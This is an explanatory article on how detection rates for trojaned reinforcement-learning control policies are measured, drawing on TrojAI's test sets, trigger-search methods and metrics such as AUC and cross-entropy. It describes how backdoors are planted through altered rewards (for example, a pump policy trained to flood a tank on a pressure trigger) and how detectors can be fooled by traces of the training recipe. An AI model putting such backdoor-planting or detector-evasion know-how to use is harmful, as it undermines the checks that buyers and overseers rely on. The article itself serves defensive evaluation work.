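# How detection rates for trojaned control policies are measured, and where they mislead

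## What is a trojaned control policy, and what does a detector say about it?

A control policy is the function that turns a controller's observations into actions. In a learned controller, that function is a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training instead of from rules written by an engineer. A trojaned control policy is one in which somebody has deliberately hidden a behaviour, which security researchers call a trojan or backdoor. The controller works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations, and then it acts harmfully. Nobody can read a neural network the way a programmer reads source code, so researchers have built detectors, which are programs that examine a finished policy and return a score for how likely it is to be trojaned.

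### The control loop

For example, *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulated control tasks modelled on real ones, includes a town's water network whose pumps a learned policy must run. At each time step, the policy receives an observation: the tank levels, the pressures at the pipe junctions, an estimate of total demand and the time of day. It then outputs an action, which in this task is a choice of which pumps to run. With $P$ pumps there are $2^P$ possible actions, so four pumps give sixteen. A hydraulic simulator then computes the network's next state and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that rises as the network meets more of the town's demand and falls as the tanks get closer to overflowing.

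Reinforcement learning runs this loop repeatedly and adjusts the neural network's parameters (its weights) so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Formally, the goal is to find the parameters that maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the water task, a policy trained this way did better than the default control rules in the water network's configuration file.

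The reward is used only during training. An operator who installs the finished policy receives a file of parameters with no record of what the training rewarded.

### How a changed reward plants a trojan

Suppose that the firm training the pump policy wants to be able to flood a tank on command. It picks a trigger, say an unusual combination of pressures at two junctions that someone with access to a valve could produce. In most training episodes (an episode is one run of the simulator from start to finish) it leaves the reward alone. In the rest it makes the trigger appear, and from that moment it rewards overflow. The training algorithm itself needs no alteration. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, write the result as

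$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if the trigger is present,} \\ \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the observed state. The branch is visible only in the formula. In the policy itself a single set of weights produces both behaviours, and there is no line of code for an inspector to find.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give much the same recipe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme and competition. They consider the altered reward the most important ingredient, and often a sufficient one. In one of their tasks, once the trigger appears, the reward for the rest of the episode is $1 - R$, where $R$ is the original reward, so success counts as failure. The best ratio of clean to triggered training varied with the trojan and the task.

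The early demonstration is now history. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, trained policies to play six Atari video games and used a 3-by-3 patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. When the patch was present and the policy took the attacker's chosen action, they set the reward to +1; for any other action they set it to −1. Tampering with 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough. (Trojans that produced random actions in place of a chosen one needed more.)

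Later attacks require less control over training. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted trojans by changing a simulator's behavior but not the rewards, and showed that these trojans can carry over to real robots. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that edits a trained policy's parameters and needs no data.

### Why normal testing misses it

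Kiourti and colleagues define the attacker's aim in terms of expected total reward. Let $R(\pi, E)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, $\pi^*$ a clean policy, $\tilde\pi$ the trojaned one, and $\tilde E$ the same environment with the trigger present. The attacker wants $|R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde\pi, E)|$ to be very small, so that the two policies perform alike in ordinary use, and $R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde\pi, \tilde E)$ to be as large as possible. They also require $|R(\pi^*, E) - R(\pi^*, \tilde E)|$ to be small. Without this requirement, any pattern that lowers every policy's reward would count as a trigger, and the definition would not distinguish a trojan from ordinary fragility.

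An acceptance test measures performance in $E$, where the attacker has tried to make the trojaned policy perform the same as a clean one. *TrojDRL*'s figures for the game Breakout show how well this can succeed. They are the average number of game states before the policy lost a life.

| Policy | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 613 | 723 |
| Trojaned to take a chosen action; attacker could alter actions in training | 660 | 24 |
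| Trojaned to take a chosen action; attacker could not alter actions | 621 | 26 |
| Trojaned to act at random | 741 | 20 |

Without the trigger, the standard deviations range from 364 to 549, so the differences in that column are not meaningful. If anything, a tester who relied on the averages would have preferred a trojaned policy to the clean one.

Longer testing helps only if the trigger appears during the tests. The programme page for *TrojAI*, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, notes that an effective trigger must be rare in normal operation, because a common one would degrade the system and make its users suspicious. If a trigger arises by chance in one episode out of 100,000, a buyer who runs 1,000 test episodes has a 99% chance of never seeing it. If the trigger appears only when someone tampers with the sensor signal, simulation without tampering will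 never produce it.

For someone who knows the trigger, the natural measure of a trojan is its attack success rate, the share of trials with the trigger present in which the hidden behaviour occurs. Kiourti and colleagues used an early version, the percentage of triggered states in which the policy took the target action. Success is easy to define for an image classifier, because the label either is the attacker's or isn't. For a controller, someone has to decide which behaviour counts. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes tools for generating trojaned models in bulk. These tools compute success automatically for classifiers but leave the definition for policies to whoever writes the training code. Suppose a pump policy switches on the wrong pump at every trigger but floods the tank only half the time. Its success rate is 100% if success means switching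 on the wrong pump, and 50% if it means flooding the tank.

### The buyer's position

TrojAI assumed that a third party develops the model and a procurement office must validate it. The buyer has the finished policy and perhaps a simulator of the plant, while the supplier keeps the training data, the reward and any trigger. Chen and colleagues point out that practitioners increasingly take pre-trained policies from vendors or public repositories because training a controller requires a lot of simulation and tuning. The threat is so far prospective. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detection methods, when run on models from public repositories, had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

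Some buyers get a policy's parameters, while others can only send it observations and watch the actions that come back. Chen and colleagues compared nine defences and listed six as needing the parameters and five as needing clean data. A detector with a high detection rate may therefore be useless to a buyer who lacks the parameters or clean data it needs.

Published work also uses the word "detection" for two tasks. One is judging a whole policy before anyone installs it, which is the judgement a buyer needs when deciding whether to buy. The other is watching an installed policy for the moment when a trigger fires. Guo and Huang's system does the second. It records how the policy behaves in a clean environment, fits a statistical model to those records, and raises an alarm at any time step where the pairing of observation and action looks unlike anything in them. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes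 another online defence, which looks for drift in a policy's behaviour. Such monitors can be valuable in a plant, but their success rates are measured over time steps, so they cannot be compared with rates measured over policies, even when papers call both "detection performance".

### Three ways to examine a finished policy

Weight analysis examines a network's parameters without running it. The analyst reduces the weights to summary numbers, such as averages, norms and singular values, and trains a classifier on those numbers from policies known to be clean or trojaned. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports that even a simple linear classifier can work surprisingly well when trained on enough representative models, but warns that signs of tampering may be very hard to find in a network much larger than its task requires.

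Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off hidden behaviour. For two-player games, *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains an opponent that earns reward whenever the policy being tested loses reward, while Chen and colleagues explore a tree of possible opponent moves in a simulator. The search takes a lot of computation because the trigger may be a sequence of actions of unknown length.

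Detectors in a third family test how actions respond to observations. They measure how much the policy's preference for each action shifts when one part of the observation changes slightly. The table of these rates of change is called the Jacobian. Reese and colleagues describe one such detector from the research institute SRI International. It computes Jacobians on trigger-free observations and passes them to a classifier trained on known examples. In an illustration from a grid world with lethal lava squares, the observations counted against stepping into the lava for the clean policy but not for the trojaned one.

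Both weight analysis and SRI's Jacobian test learn from a labelled collection of policies. Their scores measure resemblance to the trojans in that collection, which another attacker's trojan may not resemble. Trigger inversion avoids this dependence in principle, but it still requires assumptions about what a trigger looks like and what harm it does. PolicyCleanse assumes that a trojan lowers its policy's reward, which fits an attacker who wants the policy to lose but would fit less well an attacker who wants subtler misbehaviour.

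### From score to verdict

Suppose a buyer runs a detector on the pump policy and gets a score of 0.62 on the 0-to-1 scale that TrojAI used. Somebody must choose a threshold to turn that score into a verdict. The detector would flag the policy as trojaned at a threshold of 0.5 but pass it at 0.7.

PolicyCleanse applies such a threshold to the target policy's reward. Its trained opponent acts for a set number of steps and then stands still, while the examiner adds up that reward over about 50 more steps. The extra steps are needed because a triggered policy takes a while to fail visibly. In a running game between simulated ants, Guo and colleagues count the opponent's moves as a trigger if the lost reward exceeds a threshold $T$. They repeat the search under different random starting conditions and compute the share of runs that found a trigger. Accepting or rejecting a policy based on that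 share requires a second threshold.

Once the thresholds are in place, every examination ends in one of four ways.

| | Detector flags the policy | Detector passes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy is trojaned** | True positive: the buyer avoids the trojan | False negative: the buyer installs it |
| **Policy is clean** | False positive: the buyer rejects or re-examines a sound controller | True negative: the buyer installs a sound controller |

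The true-positive rate is the share of trojaned policies that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean policies that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout TrojAI, because badly trained models and trojaned ones can make very similar mistakes, and detectors confused the two.

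A headline figure usually covers only part of that table. Chen and colleagues report over 99% detection success in a contest between simulated humanoids. They define detection as finding a sequence of moves that makes a trojaned policy perform badly, so a reader can't tell from this figure alone how often the same search would flag a clean policy. A claim of "95% detected" is also incomplete. It could be the true-positive rate at a threshold that suited the test, or the share of all verdicts, on clean and trojaned policies together, that were correct. A program that flagged every policy would detect 100% of the trojaned ones. What, then, can a buyer with one policy of unknown origin conclude from the verdict of a detector that is said to catch 95% of trojans?

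## Which clean and trojaned policies are detectors tested on?

The 95% detection rate depends first on the policies used to measure it. Whoever builds a test set chooses how to train the clean policies, how to plant trojans in the others, and which of the results are good enough to keep, and each choice affects the rate. TrojAI built four collections of clean and trojaned control policies, and its evaluators have described in some detail how they made them.

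### How TrojAI ran its tests

IARPA funded the TrojAI programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran the tests, and researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) did most of the work on the reinforcement-learning trojans. For each detection round, the evaluators trained clean and trojaned models for one task and divided them into training, test and holdout sets.

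The organizers published the training set with its labels for competing teams to learn from, but the test set stayed on NIST's machines. Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained software package, NIST ran it on the hidden models with the network disconnected, and the score appeared on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues say this arrangement was chosen to match the buyer's situation and to stop teams from inspecting the models by hand, which would have defeated the purpose of building automatic detectors.

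A team could submit roughly every twelve hours, often enough to improve its score by trial and error without getting better at finding trojans. The holdout set was there to detect this, since a detector that did well on the test set and badly on the holdout set had overfitted.

The evaluators also deliberately released fewer training models in later rounds. Majurski (2023), in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, told competitors that one reinforcement-learning round would open with a single example policy and that more would follow whenever scores levelled off. The training set for that round eventually reached 222 policies, so leaderboard scores from its first and last weeks come from detectors that had very different numbers of examples to draw on. NIST added a leaderboard column to record which release each detector had used.

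Some of the once-hidden sets are now public. Since August 2025, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the public catalogue of TrojAI's models, has listed the test set for the first reinforcement-learning round. NIST has also released that round's holdout set. Anyone who now reports a detection rate on those policies could have tuned the detector on them.

### The four environments

*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the APL team built the environments and trojans. DRL is deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network. Three of the four environments are small grid worlds, and the fourth is a physics simulation of a wheeled robot.

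In **LavaWorld**, the policy steers an agent from the top-left corner of a grid to a goal square in the bottom-right. A line of deadly lava squares with one gap crosses the grid. The policy sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of the agent, as an array of whole numbers from 0 to 10 that encode what each square holds. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. Ashcraft and colleagues make the trigger by either multiplying the whole array by a constant between 10 and 24 or adding a constant between 20 and 200, and wrapping any result above 255 around to zero. When triggered, the policy walks into the lava. No layout of the grid produces such an array, so a real attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the sensor and the network.

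About half of the LavaWorld policies use a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the grid, and the rest use a fully connected one. The team trained both kinds with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. To plant a trojan, they ran ten copies of the environment in parallel, eight normal and two with the trigger and the altered reward.

**Randomized LavaWorld** uses the same algorithm, the same eight-to-two mixture and the same networks in slightly different sizes, but it scatters ten lava squares at random over an 11-by-11 grid. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, and a trojaned policy that sees the cross walks into one of those squares. This is an in-distribution trigger, meaning that it can occur in the normal environment, so an attacker needs only to arrange the scene. If the ten squares fall at random on the 79 free squares inside the grid's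 outer wall, a cross appears in roughly one layout in 2,000, and the agent will not see every one.

In **Colorful Memory**, the agent starts in a room with a ball or a key, then goes down a corridor and must choose the matching object from the two at the far end. It cannot see the room and the far end at once, so it has to remember the first object. APL therefore used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and again trained it with PPO. Each wall square takes one of six colours at random. The trigger is a particular colouring of nine squares at the far end, three in the starting room, or all twelve, and it makes the policy choose the wrong object.

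Some of these triggers are far rarer than others. Nine squares can be coloured in $6^9$, or about ten million, ways, but three squares in only 216. If all colours were equally likely, a buyer who ran 1,000 ordinary test episodes would have a 99% chance of setting off a three-square trigger at least once. The buyer would see about five wrong choices, which would look like ordinary error.

In **Modified Safety Gymnasium**, a three-wheeled robot must drive to a green target and avoid a red hazard while teal cubes move around randomly. Its policy receives distances and directions from a simulated lidar (a sensor that measures range with light) and sets the speed of two wheels, so both observations and actions are continuous. The trojaned policy heads for the hazard when two cubes hold fixed angles and a fixed distance from the robot as it moves. APL used fully connected networks with two or three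 hidden layers and trained them with its own algorithm, OPAC². Ashcraft and colleagues are unsure whether this trigger counts as in-distribution, because randomly moving cubes could be in the formation at any one moment but would hardly ever hold it. They note that this distinction does not matter for their policies, whose networks receive only one moment's observation at a time.

The table shows the size that Reese and colleagues list for each set, and the behaviour that Ashcraft and colleagues measured in the policies they analysed.

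| Environment | Training / test / holdout policies | Task success without trigger: clean, trojaned | Hidden behaviour with trigger: clean, trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 238 / 238 / 238 | 98%, 98–99% | no figure, 98% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 222 / 296 / 296 | 100%, 100% | 23–25%, 93% |
| Colorful Memory | 48 / 48 / 48 | 100%, 100% | 2–5%, 100% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 80 / 80 / 80 | 99%, 98% | 3–4%, 98% |

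In the last column, the 23–25% for clean policies in Randomized LavaWorld is high, probably mostly because the scoring counted reaching the goal as correct whenever the agent had not seen the cross. The missing LavaWorld entry is a bigger problem. A clean policy has never encountered an observation twenty times too large, and without a measurement we can't tell how often it would also enter the lava. Kiourti and colleagues' definition of a trojan requires that the trigger leave a clean policy's reward almost unchanged, so applying it here would require that measurement.

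### How many of the policies are trojaned?

TrojAI produced 19,264 models across all its rounds, and according to Reese and colleagues, roughly half were trojaned. NIST's catalogue describes the trojaned share only as "a known percentage" in its entries for the LavaWorld, Safety Gymnasium and Colorful Memory test sets and the Randomized LavaWorld training set.

For three of the four rounds, other published counts suggest an even split between clean and trojaned policies. Ashcraft and colleagues analysed 119 of each in LavaWorld, 24 of each in Colorful Memory, and 40 of each in Safety Gymnasium. The total for each environment matches the size of its test set.

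Reese and colleagues' analysis of the detectors provides a second check on the split between clean and trojaned policies in Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium. For Colorful Memory, they divided the detectors' verdicts by how much reward the policy earned for the hidden behaviour when the trigger was present, with the cut at 0.656. Clean policies average about 0.03 on that measure and trojaned ones more than 0.9, and exactly half of the verdicts fell on each side. The corresponding cut for Safety Gymnasium also divides the verdicts in half. There is no such check for the 296 test policies in Randomized LavaWorld, so the best guide there is the programme's overall split.

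Splitting a test set equally between clean and trojaned policies makes it easy to measure errors on both, but the split doesn't reflect how common trojans are among policies on sale. The number of policies also matters. The Colorful Memory test set has 24 trojaned policies, so one extra miss lowers the true-positive rate by about four percentage points, compared with less than one point in LavaWorld.

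### What the selection left out

Training depends partly on chance, and many runs fail. Ashcraft and colleagues counted how many of their runs reached 95% success, including runs with triggers and network settings not shown in the table above.

| Environment | Clean runs that learned the task | Trojan runs that learned the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92%) | 242 of 450 (54%) |
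| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50%) | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

The team analysed only the policies that trained successfully, except in Safety Gymnasium, where they kept every policy because almost every run worked. In Randomized LavaWorld, a policy had to reach 90% on the ordinary task, and a trojaned policy also had to reach 90% on the hidden behaviour. In Colorful Memory, the threshold was 100%.

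NIST has published many of the rejects. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models across the programme, well over the number in the competition. The leftovers include 349 from Randomized LavaWorld, 396 from Colorful Memory and 240 from Safety Gymnasium. According to the leftovers entry in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some were spares, while others missed the release criteria for accuracy or attack success rate. The proportion of spares must vary a lot between rounds. In Safety Gymnasium, the 240 leftovers and 240 competition policies add up to the 480 runs in the table, all but one of which succeeded, so those leftovers are nearly all spares. The Colorful Memory figures also add up to the table's total of 540, but 208 of those runs failed.

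Reese and colleagues had a good reason to insist on accurate models, because detectors tended to confuse badly trained models with trojaned ones. As a result, the false-positive rates from these rounds describe well-trained clean policies and may not apply to the mediocre ones a buyer will sometimes be offered.

Selecting trojaned policies for attack success has a similar effect on the true-positive rate. Of the 741 trojan runs in Randomized LavaWorld, 622 learned the ordinary task and only 99 learned the hidden behaviour, so at least 523 produced a competent policy with a weak trojan or none. An attacker might be content with a trojan that works six times in ten, but testing a detector only on near-perfect trojans doesn't show how often it would find a weaker one. I would guess less often than it finds near-perfect ones, though a weak trojan might also leave a policy half-broken in a way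 that is easy to spot.

Checking attack success does guard against mislabelled models. In TrojAI's first image-classification round, a software bug left four models labelled as trojaned although they contained no trigger. NIST found two in the training set and two in the test set. A detector that correctly classified the two test models as clean would have been marked wrong on both.

### Random weights or a shared parent

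Detection difficulty also depends on how the evaluators start training, most of all for weight analysis. An attacker can train a network from scratch, starting with random weights, or fine-tune a finished network, which means training it a little further.

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a hundred models from one parent. Each ends up close to the parent, and any given weight has much the same function in all of them. An analyst who has the parent can subtract its weights from a model's weights to see what changed. The difference reflects ordinary fine-tuning and, if the model is trojaned, also includes the changes that implement the trojan.

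Policies trained from scratch lack this common frame. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 64 units therefore has $64!$ equivalent arrangements, and the random starting weights determine which one training reaches. The weight in row 10, column 17 of one policy then doesn't correspond to the weight at the same position in another, so a classifier that compares weights by position is mostly comparing noise.

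One remedy is to sort the weights of each layer by size before comparing them, which discards their positions but keeps the distribution of values. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tests this on image classifiers from another competition, all trained from random weights. It measures AUC, the chance that a random trojaned model scores above a random clean one, for which guessing gives 0.5. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. A third set of models improved from 0.71 to 1.0, and a fourth was at 1.0 either way. On TrojAI models fine-tuned from a shared parent, sorting lowered the AUC because the weights' positions were informative. For one network type, it fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

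TrojAI's reinforcement-learning policies all started from random weights. Reese and colleagues say that the programme trained from scratch whenever it could, to make detection harder and more realistic. This did make weight analysis harder, though they report that trigger inversion worked better on such models. How realistic it is depends on the supplier. Their threat model includes an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it under a similar name. A buyer who suspected this and could get the original model would face an easier problem than the one in these rounds.

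On LavaWorld, the same linear classifier separated clean from trojaned policies almost perfectly even without sorting, which is surprising if parameter order is arbitrary. Some parameters do keep the same position across networks, because each output unit, for example, stands for a fixed action. Part of the signal may be in those parameters, but that wouldn't explain what the signal is.

### Traces of the training recipe

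A detector trained on labelled policies will use anything that separates the clean group from the trojaned group. That includes the trojan itself, but also any difference in how the two groups were trained, and one pipeline can easily contain several such differences.

In LavaWorld, the clean and trojaned policies may also differ in how long they were trained, because training stopped under different conditions. Ashcraft and colleagues paused training every 100,000 observations, tested the policy on 100 episodes and stopped if it met the criteria. A clean policy had to reach the goal 98% of the time. A trojaned policy had to do that and also enter the lava in more than 95% of triggered episodes. Meeting both conditions will usually take longer than meeting one, so the trojaned policies probably had more training. Longer training changes a policy's weights even when there is no trojan, so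 a detector that relies on weights could be picking up training length instead.

In Colorful Memory, clean and trojaned policies behaved differently even without the trigger. Both chose the right object every time, but the clean policies averaged a reward of 0.91 to 0.93 and the trojaned ones 0.97. The reward for a success in these grid worlds is $1 - 0.9\,t/T$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken and $T$ the maximum allowed. The shortfall from 1 is proportional to the number of steps, so the trojaned policies needed less than half as many on average. Ashcraft and colleagues also found that trojan runs in this environment learned the clean task more reliably than clean runs did, and suggest that the extra training may be the reason.

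A detector could run each policy without any trigger, time it, and flag the quick ones. It would probably score well on this population but be useless to a buyer.

Reese and colleagues' analysis offers weak evidence that the competitors' detectors relied partly on how polished a policy was. Seventeen detectors classified the 48 Colorful Memory policies and were right 95% of the time for the eight policies with the lowest ordinary reward, against 85% for the other forty. Going by the averages above, those eight were probably clean, and detectors that relied partly on polish would be especially likely to clear slow, clean policies. But eight policies are very few, and there are other possible explanations.

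Training with the trigger can leave a trace unrelated to malicious behavior. A trojaned LavaWorld policy has trained on numbers up to 255, while its clean counterpart has trained on none above 10. A detector might pick up this wider range of training inputs and miss the link between the unusual numbers and the lava. It would then flag a harmless policy whose supplier had trained it on badly scaled data to make it robust.

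An evaluator could separate these possibilities with better-matched clean policies. The most useful would be sham-trojaned policies, which are trained with the trigger in two environments out of ten, like trojaned ones, but with the reward unchanged. They learn to behave normally when the trigger appears, so if a detector flags them as often as trojaned policies, it is detecting exposure to the trigger. Training clean and trojaned policies for the same number of steps would remove differences caused by the stopping rule. Starting them in pairs from the same random weights would remove differences caused by initialization.

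Policies that went through the full trojaning procedure but never acquired the hidden behaviour would also make a good test, and many may already exist. At least 523 runs in Randomized LavaWorld fit that description or come close, and NIST's leftover models probably include some. A detector that flagged most of these policies would be detecting traces of the procedure rather than a working trojan. NIST warns that leftover models may be poorly trained, so an evaluator would have to choose ones that still did the ordinary task well.

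A detector that recognizes the training recipe rather than the trojan would still catch an attacker who followed the same recipe. But a buyer reads "95% detected" as the detection rate for trojans in general, and an attacker who used a different rule for when to stop training could leave none of the traces that the figure depended on.

### Populations in research papers

TrojAI's test sets contain 48 to 296 policies each, which is large for this field. In 2020, Karra and colleagues demonstrated their software on a single agent that played the video game *Boxing*. They counted the agent as trojaned once it averaged at least 50 points in normal games and less than −50 in games with the trigger. Over 100 final games of each kind, it averaged 52 points without the trigger and −63 with it.

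More recent papers on defences often count episodes. *BehaviorGuard* gives results averaged over 1,000 rounds in each environment. That many rounds can describe one policy's behaviour well, but if they all come from one trojaned policy, they sample only one trojan. Chen and colleagues tested their search on two simulated contests, a mobile-phone network, and Atari games. To check for false positives in the contests and the phone network, they ran the trojaned policy without its trigger. This shows that the policy does not fail spontaneously, but the control included no independently trained clean policies, so it cannot show how often the search would find a "trigger" in a policy that has none.

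Guo and Huang do have separate clean policies, which they took from public repositories. They built the trojaned ones themselves, following the methods of earlier attacks. Besides the trojan, the two sets therefore differ in who trained them, and possibly in software version, settings and length of training. This may matter little for a monitor that watches behaviour step by step, but a weight-analysis detector trained on the same collection could reach 100% by learning to recognise which source each policy came from.

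## What do the reported figures measure, and how is the threshold chosen?

Even when the clean and trojaned policies are perfectly matched, the meaning of "95% detected" depends on the measure, which may be the true-positive rate, the accuracy, the AUC, or one that a paper introduces. Two detectors can have the same scores on most of these measures while one is far more useful to a buyer.

### Two detectors, twenty policies

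This example uses ten clean and ten trojaned pump policies, and two detectors that each give every policy a score between 0 and 1. The scores are invented and take only a few values, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean policies | all score 0.10 | nine score 0.10, one scores 0.99 |
| Ten trojaned policies | nine score 0.90, one scores 0.01 | all score 0.90 |

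At a threshold of 0.5, A misses one trojaned policy and B flags one clean one. Let $TP$, $FN$, $FP$ and $TN$ be the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Then

$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+FP+TN}.$$

A has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0%, while B has 100% and 10%. Both have an accuracy of 95%. Precision, $TP/(TP+FP)$, is the share of flagged policies that are trojaned. It is 100% for A and 91% for B, although B's would fall if trojaned policies were rarer.

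All of these depend on the threshold, but the AUC does not. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, and the AUC is the area under it. It is also the share of clean–trojaned pairs in which the trojaned policy scores higher, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_T\, n_C}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_C}\left(\mathbf{1}[t_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[t_i = c_j]\right),$$

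where $t_i$ are the scores of the $n_T$ trojaned policies and $c_j$ those of the $n_C$ clean ones. Here there are 100 pairs. In A, nine trojaned policies beat all ten clean ones and the tenth beats none. In B, all ten trojaned policies beat nine of the clean ones. That makes 90 pairs in each case, so both AUCs are 0.90.

Cross-entropy treats each score as a stated probability that the policy is trojaned. With $y_i = 1$ for a trojaned policy, $y_i = 0$ for a clean one and $p_i$ for the score, it is

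$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

A lower log loss is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 gets $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For both A and B, nineteen of the scores each add $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ to the total, and the one mistake adds $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The average is 0.33, and about 70% of it comes from a single policy.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
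|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 95% | 95% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| True-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
| False-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
| True-positive rate with at most 1% false positives | 90% | 0% |

The last row shows a difference between A and B that does not appear in the three identical summary figures. With ten clean policies, a false-positive rate of at most 1% means no false alarms. A meets that condition at a threshold of 0.5 and catches nine trojans, while B meets it only above 0.99, where it catches none. A bigger test set would not remove the difference, because whenever 10% of clean policies score higher than every trojaned one, any threshold low enough to catch a trojan gives a false-positive rate of at least 10%.

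An AUC close to 1 narrows the range of possible detection rates at zero false alarms, but the range can still be wide. With sixty clean and sixty trojaned models, an AUC of 0.992 means that in about 29 of the 3,600 clean-trojaned pairs, the clean model scores higher. If all 29 pairs involve the same trojaned model, the detector can catch the other 59 without a false alarm. It can catch only 31 if they all involve the same clean model, because that model scores above 29 trojaned ones.

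### Why TrojAI stopped ranking by cross-entropy

TrojAI's leaderboard initially ranked detectors by cross-entropy. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a team had to score below 0.3465 to complete the first round, half the score of a detector that always answers 0.5. Detectors A and B would both have passed.

Either detector could also have improved its score without getting better at finding trojans. Clipping A's scores to between 0.05 and 0.95 reduces the loss on the missed trojan from 4.6 to 3.0 and the cross-entropy from 0.33 to 0.25, without changing any verdict or the order of the policies. Reese and colleagues report that competitors soon learned to do this and spent significant time adjusting their probabilities. In round 11, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

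Another team went further in round 12 and submitted a detector that could give only two scores, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. The same team's detector with unrestricted scores had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but an AUC of 0.992, the highest of the round.

Those figures are enough to work out the errors of the two-value detector. When a score has only two values, the AUC is $(1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR})/2$, where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Giving 0 to even one trojaned model would have brought a penalty too large for an average of 0.147, so the detector must have caught them all. An AUC of 0.958 then implies that it flagged about one clean model in twelve. (With equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, those errors give a cross-entropy of 0.147, as they should.)

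TrojAI eventually made AUC its primary measure. Teams could then no longer gain by clipping their scores, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But a team could top the leaderboard without proposing a threshold, which a buyer needs to decide whether a model is trojaned.

Reese and colleagues tested the settings of several detectors, one of which seems to be that unrestricted entry from round 12, since its AUC and cross-entropy match. To test a setting, they retrained the detector with 128 different values of it, ran each version on 119 models, and counted the scores that fell on the wrong side of 0.5. For two of the settings, the total was exactly 1,024 errors, or eight per version, which suggests that those settings made no difference and the same eight models were misclassified each time. Five of the eight were clean and three were trojaned. At a threshold of 0.5, then, the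 detector with the best AUC of its round caught 57 of 60 trojaned models (95%) and flagged 5 of 59 clean ones (8.5%). Another threshold may well have given a better balance, but the AUC doesn't show which one.

### How two trigger searches reach a verdict

PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse, the two trigger searches for control policies, each need two thresholds and don't start from a score. The first threshold sets how bad a failure must be, and the second sets how many searches must succeed.

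PolicyCleanse trains its opponent with PPO. The opponent acts for 40 steps in the running game between simulated ants, or for 10 steps in the games between simulated humanoids, and then stands still. If the policy loses more reward than the threshold while the opponent stands still, the opponent gets a bonus of 1,000. Otherwise it gets a penalty of 1,000, so training favours moves that do lasting damage. A full run of 2,500 training iterations took Guo and colleagues about six hours on one graphics card.

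Plan2Cleanse searches a tree of possible moves instead of training an opponent. At each branch, it picks either a random new move or one close to the most damaging move found so far, then runs the game forward and passes the worst outcome back up the tree. It replays the most promising sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure. Chen and colleagues needed an average of 46 simulator steps per trigger in the humanoid game, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

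For ants, both methods define a failure as an outlier. The examiner first records the policy's lost reward in 500 reference episodes, $R_1, \dots, R_{500}$, and computes

$$T = m + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_i |R_i - m|, \qquad m = \operatorname{median}_i R_i.$$

Any loss above $T$ counts as a trigger. If the losses follow a bell curve, the factor 1.4826 converts the median deviation into a standard deviation, so $T$ lies four standard deviations above the typical loss. For the reference episodes, Guo and colleagues use an opponent that does nothing, and Chen and colleagues use one that moves at random.

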